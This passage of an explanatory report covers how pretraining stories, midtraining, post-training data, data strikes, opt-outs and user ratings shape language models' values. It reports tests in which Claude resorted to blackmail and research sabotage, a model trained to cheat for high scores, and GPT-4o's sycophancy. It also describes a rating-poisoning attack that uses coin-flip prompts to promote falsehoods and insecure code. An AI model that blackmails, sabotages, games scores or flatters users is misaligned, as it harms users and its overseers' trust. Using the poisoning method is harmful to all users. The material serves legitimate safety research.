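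Two findings support this explanation. First, in a related test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the character called Claude and had changed the model's general idea of an AI less. Second, training on 14 million tokens of new stories, about 140 novels' worth, reduced misbehaviour significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. They showed an AI acting according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should think and behave.

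But new stories might improve a model's behaviour even if the old stories about evil AI had done no harm. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test for that harm directly, which would have meant removing the old stories from the pretraining data and training the model again.

Kutasov and colleagues then combined stories with other documents about the constitution. A large, carefully made set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories describe an AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries, handles criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. They don't know whether these details matter or any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

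It isn't clear why fiction worked here when Silverbook's novels did so poorly, but any of several differences could explain it. Anthropic's stories showed an AI's reasons as well as its actions, whereas the AI in Silverbook's novels was often a minor character. Anthropic also trained on its documents in a separate stage after pretraining and used much more capable models.

Some of the largest improvements came from example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in situations much like those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then reached the same level with just 3 million tokens (about 30 novels'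 worth) of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces a moral dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

### Does later training matter more?

The AI Futures Project's main objection to self-fulfilling misalignment is that pretraining influences a model's values only slightly. The group points out that Claude behaves mostly like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and very little like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most people who write online care less about them. The group expected reinforcement learning on difficult problems to use a growing share of computing power and therefore to influence values more.

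It also cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats to get a high score. Claude became more likely to cheat, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

One reader argued in a comment on the group's post that post-training can't cover every situation, and that a model may fall back on characters it learned in pretraining when a situation differs enough from the examples. Kutasov and colleagues later gave much the same explanation for the blackmail.

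*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how the two kinds of training interact. It used an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters, and each version of it trained on 190 million tokens of these documents, about 1,900 novels' worth.

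The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. These examples taught the task but gave no reason to prefer either motive. When the two later conflicted, the large model usually followed the motive it had learned from the earlier documents. The version trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on profit chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time.

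Next, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing a cheaper crew. The model trained on the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, so a few clear examples had outweighed a huge number of documents. In conversation, the model still answered correctly about the charter and expressed support for it about as often as before, so asking a model about its principles may not reveal how it will act.

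The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. For the other two, the documents raised the largest model's compliance from 19% to 53%. This improvement was smaller when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those two rules.

These findings largely support the AI Futures Project's view. Later training usually prevails where it clearly demonstrates what to do. But pretraining text can matter in situations that later training leaves open, and developers can't foresee every situation. *Model Spec Midtraining* likewise reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can develop different values if earlier documents explained the same behaviour differently. According to Anthropic, such documents improved results whether fine-tuning used 1,250 examples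 or 80,000.

Whether the influence lasts probably depends on later training. In OpenAI's experiment, models trained on good and bad examples differed little on realistic tests after reasoning training with no safety component. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning aimed at avoiding harm, and the benefit persisted. Their later training pushed in the same direction as the documents, which an outside author can't arrange because the developer controls that training.

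### What the public wrote and what developers added

Nearly all the large effects came from text that researchers or developers had generated with language models and added to the training data themselves, choosing the message, amount and timing. Silverbook's novels also went directly into the test models' training data, because he worked with the researchers who trained those models. He posted the collection online as a compressed file, not as thousands of web pages for a crawler to find.

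The public's writing still shapes how a model predicts an AI will behave, before anyone corrects those predictions. Millions of people had this effect together without intending to, and no single writer is likely to change it much. The AI Futures Project calls its own scenario "a drop in the ocean". It also argues that if stories about bad AI turn out to be a problem, developers should filter their data, because asking everyone in the world to stop writing about the subject would be hopeless. Nor does a company need the public to write better stories if it can change a model's behaviour with 140 novels' worth of its own.

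Writers may therefore have more influence by persuading the people who choose the training data. Tice and colleagues say that their study wouldn't exist without essays by four writers, including Alex Turner's 2025 essay on self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander's joke also led to the novels, which the researchers then tested. In both cases the writing changed what people did with models, whether or not any model learned from it directly.

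Alexander had an even more direct opportunity to influence what models learn. A man with strong connections at major AI companies told him about a plan to train models on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics. Alexander argued for half an hour that this was a bad idea, but the man said he would do it anyway and invited him to recommend books. Alexander couldn't think of any, though a book in a collection that small would have far more weight than it would on the open web.

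## Withholding data: strikes, opt-outs and bargaining

Writers who hope to influence a model usually want its developer to have their text, but other people would rather withhold theirs because they object to how a company behaves or want a share of what it earns. If the company needs their data, threatening to withhold it could give these people some bargaining power, known as data leverage.

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways people can use their data to put pressure on a company. In a data strike, they withhold or delete data the company depends on. In conscious data contribution, they give data to a rival they prefer. In data poisoning, they add bad examples to the data, but if the company finds and deletes these, the effect is only that of a data strike.

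A data strike is easier to join than a boycott. A Facebook user can keep messaging relatives while ignoring sponsored posts, and an Amazon customer can keep shopping but stop writing reviews. Contributing data to a rival is easier still, because people can share a copy of their data without giving up the service they already use.

Shared resources such as Wikipedia are a poor target for a data strike, because editors who withheld articles would hurt readers everywhere and every small developer that uses the site. If editors improved the articles instead, the companies that can afford to train the largest models would benefit most from the better free data.

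### Early simulations with film ratings

The first numbers on withholding data came from recommendation systems. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) used a million film ratings from 6,040 people. They removed some users' ratings, retrained the system and counted "hits". For example, if a user had given four or more stars to ten of the films held back for testing, they counted how many of those ten appeared in the system's top ten for that user.

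| What a random 30% of users did | Hits across all users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4% |
| Deleted their ratings but kept using the system | 76.7% |
| Deleted their ratings and left | 53.9% |

The boycott had a much larger effect, almost all of it from losing the boycotters as customers. Users who left counted as zero hits, which alone would cut the total to 70% of 77.4%, or 54.2%. Worse recommendations for the remaining users account for only a further 0.3 points.

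The strike's 0.7-point loss wiped out about half the benefit of personalisation, since a system that ranks films by their average rating, with no personalisation, loses only about 1.4 points. Netflix has valued that benefit at about $1 billion.

Strikes were weaker against a dataset with 20 times as many ratings. A 30% strike removed 37.0% of the benefit of personalisation in the larger dataset, compared with 50.2% in the smaller one. In the larger dataset, the strikers mostly made their own recommendations worse, since users who didn't strike lost only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset. To hurt those users as much as in the smaller dataset, 77% of users would have had to strike.

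A group with distinctive tastes could do more concentrated damage. When half of the horror fans went on strike, the percentage fall in hits was about seven times as large for the remaining horror fans as for other users. This might drive horror fans to a competitor, but it also means the strike does the most harm to the users who have the most in common with the strikers.

Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, tested the alternative of helping a rival. They simulated a large company with all the data and a small one with almost none, then measured how far contributions closed the gap:

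progress = (small company's score − baseline) / (large company's score − baseline)

The baseline is roughly the accuracy a company can achieve with hardly any data. If the baseline is 50%, and the large company reaches 100% while the small one reaches 70%, then the small company has made 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of the possible progress. If a simultaneous strike cuts the large company's accuracy to 90%, the figure rises to 0.2/0.4, or 50%.

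| Task | Contributors needed for 50% progress | For 80% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicting film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Classifying images | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

When 30% of users gave their data to a small rival, also going on strike by deleting it from the large company added at most 5 percentage points of progress. A company's first data helps it far more than later data does, so the same ratings help a small rival much more than losing them hurts a large company.

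The simulated rival could train its models with little computing power, though. A competitor to a leading language model needs a great deal of it as well as data, and contributors can't supply computing power by exporting their chats. The contributions also did little to help newcomers to the two recommendation services, who got no personalised results until they supplied their own data.

### What a large model loses

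Developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs, to predict how a language model's loss falls as they add data and parameters. In a common form, the part of the loss that depends on data is

B / Dᵝ

where D is the number of training tokens and B and β are constants. If a strike removes a share s of the tokens, D becomes (1 − s)D, which multiplies this part of the loss by

(1 − s)^(−β)

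With β near 0.28, a common estimate, a strike has little effect unless it is enormous. The first two rows use the shares of a 15-trillion-token corpus that would come from a writer with five million published words and from English Wikipedia.

| Text withdrawn | Share of tokens | Rise in the data part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One productive writer's life's work | 0.000044% | 0.00001% |
| English Wikipedia | 0.044% | 0.01% |
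| A very large strike | 1% | 0.3% |
| A tenth of the corpus | 10% | 3% |
| Half of the corpus | 50% | 21% |

A strike would have to cover 29% of the corpus to raise the data-dependent part of the loss by 10%. The total loss would rise by a smaller percentage, because its other parts don't depend on the amount of data. The developer may not end up with less data. The Olmo 3 team left most of its cleaned pages unused, so it could have replaced many lost pages, though probably with worse ones.

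But a model's average loss over all text hides worse performance on particular subjects. Suppose one page in a million is about peat-free compost and all of these pages disappear. Even if the model's loss on the subject doubled, its average loss would rise by only about one part in a million. A gardener using the model would notice the change long before it appeared in the developer's overall figures.

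Expert material is hard to replace for the same reason. If a group wrote 80% of the text on a subject and withdrew all of it, the data part of the loss on that subject would rise by 57%, assuming the same formula applies within a subject. This is a rough estimate, because a model also learns about a subject from related text. Text about recent events is also hard to replace, because older pages can't cover them and few other sites may have done so yet.

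### What opt-outs have changed so far

Website owners have already staged something like a strike by opting out of AI crawling. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how respecting these opt-outs affects developers' models. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that, as of January 2025, blocked at least one AI crawler on a list, which cut the tokens by 8%. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on the filtered version.

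The opt-outs made almost no difference to general ability. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the compliant model averaged 42.8% and the non-compliant model 42.5%. The small lead is probably chance, since the compliant model would be about 0.3 points behind if one test, on resolving ambiguous pronouns, were left out.

Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment tested a change in the mixture of text, not a shortage of it. That is realistic for a developer with more pages than it needs, but would be less so if opt-outs became common enough to make good text scarce.

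Fan and colleagues also simulated a much wider news blackout by removing 1,158 news publishers from the compliant data, a further 4% of the tokens. The model's average score was 42.6%, and it did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time. Other sites often repeat news. Even in the compliant data, which excluded The New York Times's own site, documents that shared a 50-word passage with the newspaper were about three-quarters as common as before, and many were republished copies. But the test questions concerned events that other sites had had time to repeat, so the results don't show how well a model would handle very recent news.

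The loss was greater for specialised knowledge. The researchers took a compliant model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, once with the blocked medical sites and once without them. Including these sites raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions drawn from biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of health and science claims. Adding blocked news sites, or blocked mathematics and science sites, did not consistently raise scores on the matching tests. In the first experiment, the compliant model was also worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting claims altered to mislead it.

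A two-point loss won't force a company to negotiate, but it fits the expectation that withdrawing data matters most where good sources are scarce. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap would grow or shrink in larger models.

Apertus, whose developers applied opt-outs retroactively, is a test at a more useful size, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that it came close to the best results of any fully open model on multilingual tests. So a developer can honour opt-outs and still build a capable model. But the team didn't train a second Apertus with the blocked pages included, so nobody knows how much the opt-outs affected its performance. Comparing it with other fully open models also sets an easy standard, because few of the strongest models are fully open.

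### Old copies and voluntary rules

In 2026 publishers tried to keep their content out of Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers use. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out of having their content stored there. In April, the News/Media Alliance, a trade group, urged Common Crawl to honour publishers' requests to remove material from dozens of websites.

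Removing data from a web archive is efficient because one removal affects everyone who downloads the archive afterwards. It doesn't change copies downloaded earlier or models that have already been trained. Companies with their own crawlers may also have their own copies of the data.

Publishers can also name those crawlers in robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary, even under the official standard published in 2022 (Chang and He, 2025, *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*). Major search engines follow the standard, while smaller or malicious crawlers often ignore it.

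Chang and He think a court could enforce the file as a contract. They argue that the owner offers access on stated conditions, and a company accepts them by sending in its crawler. They admit that only litigation can settle the question. In a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that had ignored LinkedIn's file, a US appeals court ruled that a federal law against computer abuse didn't apply. The court suggested that victims of scraping might try claims under contract, copyright or property law instead.

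Chang and He infer from an earlier case against Google that a court may treat the absence of a robots.txt file as permission to copy. Adding one takes an author almost no effort and may help in a later dispute, even if some crawlers ignore it.

Because some developers respect opt-outs and others don't, a publisher that blocks every crawler may put the most cooperative developers at a disadvantage while having little effect on the company it is angry with. The Apertus team, for example, gave up text that a less scrupulous developer would have kept.

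### Leverage over scarce data

The newsletter Data Leverage argued in 2026 that bargaining power increasingly comes from scarcer data. Companies that sell general models for specialised uses need people who can supply expert examples and judge whether the models' answers are right.

Withholding evaluation data looks especially promising. A company can train a model on millions of mediocre pages about a rare disease, but it still needs someone to judge whether the model gives safe advice. If the few specialists who could write a reliable test refuse, more web text won't help. The newsletter's argument is about incentives, though, and it gives no example of a strike by experts that forced a company to change.

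The newsletter's current example is a much larger boycott called QuitGPT, a grassroots campaign that urged people to leave ChatGPT after a dispute involving Anthropic, OpenAI and US public bodies. The campaign claimed 1.5 million participants. Use of Anthropic's Claude appeared to surge, and the singer Katy Perry seemed to endorse the switch. The newsletter calls these "noisy signals" of a public reaction.

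Even if all 1.5 million people left for good, they would be well under 1% of ChatGPT's users. Their lost subscriptions and the bad publicity probably mattered more to OpenAI than their lost data, as in the film simulations. The people who left also did not necessarily contribute data to Anthropic. Data Leverage advises people to turn off training on their chats whichever assistant they use, and someone who follows that advice can become a rival's customer without giving it chats to train on.

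The newsletter makes a good case that switching chatbots has become easier. Most of what people have stored in one is plain text that they can export, and a capable assistant can help them move it. The newsletter suggests changing assistants from time to time and keeping copies of valuable chats, so that a threat to leave is credible. More controversially, it suggests publishing less on the open web until the rules on scraping are clearer. Gwern and Cowen tell writers to do the opposite. Which advice is better depends on whether a writer cares more about influencing models or about being asked for permission and paid.

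### Why companies can often wait

A company facing a data strike can avoid giving in by buying data or by generating it, as the supplier for Trinity Large did. Synthetic text is a good substitute for ordinary explanations and exercises, but a poor one for information that no model has learned yet, such as this year's water levels in a particular bog. This strengthens the argument that strikers should concentrate on withholding scarce data.

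A licence may not involve the people who wrote the text. Reddit, for example, has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. The money goes to Reddit, and a member who objects can stop posting but has no say in the negotiation. Such a deal can also weaken a strike, because the AI company gets years of old posts from a single seller.

Strikes also suffer from free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a strike would win a concession worth $1,000 to each of ten million people, and each extra striker raises its chance of success by one in a million. The expected benefit of joining is

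$1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.001 to the person who joins

$0.001 × 10,000,000 = $10,000 to everyone together

A month's use of a useful service is worth far more to a person than a tenth of a cent, so a self-interested person won't join a data strike, although everyone would be better off if enough people did. Some will join anyway because they are angry or because their friends have joined. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of respondents said they had already stopped or changed their use of a technology company's products in protest, though quitting one app is much easier than withholding data for years.

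The problem is worse for publishers. If one newspaper withholds its articles, a rival can sell the company a report of the same event. The price the rival can ask rises as more papers join the strike, so leaving becomes more tempting.

Contributing data to a rival can also create tension between groups. Libon, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, simulated four communities with different kinds of questions, such as mathematics and common sense. They trained a small model on a much larger model's answers and written reasoning, as users might do by pooling their saved conversations. Each community did better by joining with another than by training a model alone, but the mathematics community gained the most. Libon and colleagues warn that uneven benefits might make groups unwilling to cooperate. A company could also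 alter its model's answers to make them less useful for training a rival.

### Deleting data from a trained model

A strike that only stops new data leaves the company with everything it has already collected. Privacy laws in the European Union and California let people ask a company to delete their personal data, but deletion does little to the model if the company keeps the parameters it learned from that data. Vincent and colleagues call this "data laundering". US regulators have shown they can prevent it. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

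Retraining a large language model after every deletion request would be prohibitively expensive, so researchers are developing "unlearning" methods, which try to remove an example's influence from a finished model. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, say these methods aren't yet suitable for large-scale use, and ask how much a group could change a model if they were.

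In a simple model that memorises one answer for each type of person in its data, removing some examples of a type changes nothing, because one remaining example is enough. The model has to guess only once every example of that type is gone. A group that wants an effect should therefore try to remove all the examples of particular types instead of spreading its requests across many.

This gives an advantage to people who coordinate. Suppose the data has two types, each about half of the total, and requesters can delete half of the expected total. Because the size of each type varies by chance, each has about a 50% probability of being small enough to delete completely.

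- People who can see all the data choose the smaller type. They fail only if both types are too large, so they succeed with probability 1 − ¼ = ¾.
- People who can't see the data have to pick a type blindly, and succeed with probability ½.

A successful deletion makes the model guess for half the population and get half of those guesses wrong, so its error rate rises by ¼. Deletion succeeds with probability ¾ when requests are coordinated and ½ when they are not. The expected rise in the error rate is therefore ¾ × ¼ = 3/16 with coordination, which is 1.5 times the ½ × ¼ = 1/8 expected without it.

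Cianfarani and Cohen trained a classifier on 25,000 real images, then deleted 9,000 of them, retraining after every thousand deletions. The classifier's accuracy started at about 88%.

| How they chose the deletions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| By each picture's estimated value, calculated once | 81.6% |
| By estimated value, recalculated after each round | 62.7% |

The last result required access to the whole dataset and the ability to respond to each new version of the model, and no group of users has either. It also depended heavily on the company's unlearning method. With one faster alternative to retraining, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all, so a company might satisfy a deletion law with a method that gives strikers almost no leverage.

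Deletion rights are also of limited use for web text, because they cover personal data, which may not include an argument about peat, and they don't extend to copies that other people have posted. The gardening society would find it much easier to erase its own pages than every page that makes the same point.

### Bargaining as a group

Economists and technologists have proposed data unions, which would negotiate with companies on behalf of the people who supply data. Vincent and colleagues cite a "Data Labour Union" for Facebook users that launched in the Netherlands in 2018. A union could reduce free riding by ensuring that only members are paid, and could make a strike easier to end, since the company would have someone to reach an agreement with.

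Each kind of action needs different legal support.

| Action | Law or institution it needs |
|---|---|
| Stop supplying new data | None, though privacy tools and opt-out settings help |
| Keep crawlers off a website | A court ruling or statute that makes robots.txt binding |
| Delete data a company has stored | A right to erasure, as in the EU and California |
| Remove its effect on a model | A regulator that can order retraining or the deletion of a model |
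| Move data to a rival | A right to data portability, as in the EU and Quebec, and a rival able to use the data |
| Negotiate payment or conditions | A union or guild with authority to act for its members, and possibly an exemption from competition law |

Libon and colleagues argue that under European and Quebec law, a user's personal data can include the user's questions, the chatbot's replies and the reasoning it writes before answering. If courts agree, users could use their right to data portability to take whole conversations to another developer.

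Transparency about training data would help with strikes, opt-outs and bargaining, because a union can't prove that its members' work is in a model if the developer doesn't name its sources.

An existing professional body is probably a more realistic negotiator than a new union of everyone who has posted online. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance writers whose members vote on whether to request deletion together. Such a guild would have a membership list, a way to make decisions and a large share of the text in its genre, and its members would roughly agree on what they wanted. Internet users in general have none of these advantages.

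Better tools for collective action would also serve harmful causes. Vincent and colleagues note that hate groups already exploit gaps in search results and could use other forms of data leverage for similar ends. Even a strike for a good cause can harm bystanders. If medical publishers withhold their data, patients may get worse answers, which is one reason Vincent and Hecht prefer contributing data to a rival when the technology has some benefit.

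### Whether a strike can change a model's values

Withholding text directly removes the strikers' own views from the training data. Suppose 3,150 pages in a corpus discuss peat compost, of which 1,890 favour it and 1,260 oppose it. If half of the opponents withdraw their pages in protest at AI companies, 630 opposing pages remain, and the opposing share falls from 40% to 25%, making the data more favourable to peat.

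In English state media, independent broadcasters have blocked crawlers, which has left government-controlled outlets with a larger share of the text. Fan and colleagues found that honouring opt-outs slightly reduced the proportion of news articles and left more personal blogs. Publishers who care about accuracy or consent may be more likely to block crawlers, so opt-outs that are each reasonable for the publisher can together make the data worse by the publishers' own standards.

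Contributors can avoid this problem by giving their data to a rival, because their views then go into the model they prefer. But this changes the values of the rival's model, which affects the public only if people use it.

A strike can improve the original model only by winning a concession. The strikers might demand that the company revise its written rules on a subject, let outsiders review its training examples, or put the strikers' representatives on a panel that makes these decisions. Such a concession could achieve far more than withholding text did, because the company controls fine-tuning, where a few clear examples can outweigh a huge number of documents from earlier training.

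The company will agree only if it would lose more from the strike than from the concession. Payment is relatively easy to negotiate, because a publisher can name a price and both sides know when the company has paid it. A change to the model's values is harder to negotiate, because users who disagree with the strikers may object, and the strikers need some way to check that the model's behaviour has changed, not just the company's stated policy.

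Strikers probably have the best chance of winning demands about the subject on which they are hard to replace. Doctors who write medical tests for a company's model could refuse to continue until the model stops giving a certain kind of dangerous advice. They could test the next version themselves, and the company would have its own reasons to fix the problem. They would have much less power to change the model's answers about abortion or taxes, because the company doesn't depend on them for those subjects and some customers would push the opposite way.

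## User feedback and invited contributions after pretraining

People can influence the later stages of training without going on strike. Many already contribute by rating a chatbot's replies, working as paid annotators or sitting on panels that suggest rules for a model.

A contribution can carry more weight after pretraining because the datasets are far smaller. UltraFeedback, a popular public set of preference data, has about 61,000 pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer is better. If the gardening society added 4,000 pairs about peat, they would make up about 6% of the enlarged set. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, 4,000 essays would be 0.00013% of the documents, a share almost 50,000 times smaller. Some developers use much more post-training data, but 4,000 conversations would still be 0.1% of the example conversations in Apertus.

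Post-training data also bears directly on behaviour, because an example can show an assistant answering someone who asks whether to buy peat, whereas an essay shows how a person argues about it. Post-training doesn't erase everything the model learned earlier, though. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep and shallow biases in language models* that a model's most stable habits in arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, mostly date from pretraining.

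### Example conversations set a model's stances

Developers usually start post-training with example conversations, which the model learns to imitate, and then move on to preference data. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how each kind of data affects a model's stances. The researchers trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved copies during training, and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 subjects, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

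Training on example conversations changed the models' stances quickly. When one small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed its neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. The models learned the stances most common in their data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

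Nobody built either dataset to teach opinions about immigration. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat, so the people who contributed the questions did not choose the dataset's neutral stance. Someone who donates chats to a developer may therefore be passing on another company's values instead of their own.

### Why the two answers must differ in values

Preference training had less effect when Bhatia and colleagues used two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took much the same position and differed in length, tone or style.

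The mathematics of direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, shows why this matters. For each pair, DPO moves the model's parameters in the direction

∇ log P(preferred answer) − ∇ log P(rejected answer)

where P is the probability the model gives to an answer and ∇ is the gradient, as in the influence function. Whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels out.

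Suppose two numbers could describe an answer's effect on the model, the first for its stance on peat and the second for its politeness. If the preferred answer is against peat and polite (1, 1), and the rejected one is against peat and rude (1, −1), the difference is (0, 2), so the model learns to be polite but learns nothing about peat. If the rejected answer is instead polite and in favour of peat (−1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), and the model learns to oppose peat.

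To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 questions. They then trained models to prefer one side, using DPO and two other methods, PPO and SimPO. The table shows how much the probability of supporting immigration changed.

| Training method | Ordinary pairs (UltraFeedback) | Pairs with opposite stances, support preferred |
|---|---|---|
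| PPO | +11 points | 0 |
| DPO | +2 points | +53 points |
| SimPO | +18 points | +15 points |

With DPO, the wide gap in values made a large difference. Reversing the labels to favor the answer opposing immigration moved the model only part of the way toward that position, because it initially had little tendency to oppose immigration.

The other two methods don't fit the explanation as neatly. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and the researchers found that relaxing this penalty allowed larger shifts. Ordinary pairs sometimes had noticeable effects too. On climate change, UltraFeedback raised support by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. So common preference data usually moves stances less than example conversations do, but the result depends heavily on settings that only the developer controls.

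These models were all small, but Bhatia and colleagues cite later work in which Engels and colleagues also traced the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini mainly to its example conversations.

### Four thousand choices about one value

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested preference data on a wider range of values in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as being considerate towards third parties. For each value, they searched six public datasets for pairs in which one answer clearly fitted the value better. They found 4,000 pairs each for 49 values, and trained a separate copy of four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on each value's pairs.

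The training consistently moved the models towards the chosen value when that value conflicted with another. A community could plausibly make as many comparisons as the experiment used. At two minutes each, 4,000 comparisons would take about 133 hours, or 80 minutes for each of a hundred members. But each set of comparisons in the experiment targeted a single value, and they would have less effect in a developer's much larger training mixture.

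Side effects are harder to control. Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how similar two values' written descriptions were and how similar their effects were in training (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity as it applied each value gave a better prediction, but the correlation was only 0.45. They also cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, so a group that votes for more empathy may also get changes it didn't vote for.

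One of the six sources was Community Alignment, a public preference dataset by Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues. It responds to what they call algorithmic monoculture, the concern that models and the data made with them reflect too narrow a range of human values. Liu and colleagues mixed pairs from Community Alignment with pairs from the other sources, so their experiment doesn't isolate the dataset's effect. Developers don't have to use the dataset, and the experiment doesn't show that any company has trained a deployed model on it.

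The researchers dropped the other 17 values because the public datasets had too few suitable pairs. A group of volunteers that published a few thousand good comparisons on one of those values could become the main public source for it, much as fluent speakers can supply a large part of a small language's text.

### Can a few accounts vote a falsehood into a model?

Far more people can rate a chatbot's replies than can build a dataset. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a user with an ordinary account could exploit these ratings to change a model for everyone.

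Such a user can't write the model's replies, so the attack gets the model to produce the falsehood itself. The user asks the model to flip a coin and, for example, say that a "wag" is an African jungle animal if it lands heads, or that no such animal exists if it lands tails. The user then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false statement appears. The attack uses a coin flip so that the model gives the false statement only some of the time, because ratings can't strengthen a reply the model never gives and have little effect on one it always gives.

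The researchers simulated this on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 rated replies in each training set.

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in a two-option test | In open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| The invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | Model mostly went back to its original answer |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Model mostly went back to its original answer |
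| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The model's general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

The open-ended results are much less alarming than the two-option ones, except for code. When asked what a wag was, the trained model usually answered as it would have before. When 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code may be easier to promote because the model can already write it and only has to do so more often, whereas inventing an animal means overriding what it has learned.

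As with the 250 poisoned documents, the number of bad examples seemed to matter more than their share. In the two-option test on financial news, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time when ordinary ratings outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to 1. The attack was much weaker with DPO, where the model chose the invented animal about 11% of the time in the two-option test and described it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects under the two methods comparable, which seems to overstate their similarity.

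The researchers didn't attack a commercial service, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. A provider could discard strange prompts about coins, limit how much one account counts, use only a sample of the ratings, or test the new model before releasing it. It would probably also receive far more ordinary ratings. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in a thousand left a single rating each week, 100 malicious ratings would be one in 5,000 of that week's total, about one-fiftieth of the lowest proportion the researchers tried.

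Members of the gardening society could use ratings honestly by asking the model about compost and approving the answers they agree with. They would have to let the company train on their chats, which some campaigners advise against. They would also be competing with everyone else who rates answers about compost.

### When millions of people approve of flattery

User ratings have also shifted ChatGPT's behaviour without anyone organising a campaign. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

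OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what probably went wrong. During reinforcement learning, the company scores the model's replies with several reward signals, which measure things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

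A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on user approval, the total scores are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

Training favours the frank reply until the weight w rises above 0.29, when it starts to favour flattery, even though no user's opinion has changed. The company's choice of weight can therefore matter more than thousands of extra ratings.

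The evidence for the role of ratings is OpenAI's early assessment, not an experiment that removed one change at a time. The company thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and said ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had sometimes made it worse. The role of feedback is still plausible, because people often enjoy agreement in the moment. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

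User approval misled OpenAI a second time during testing. Some of its expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

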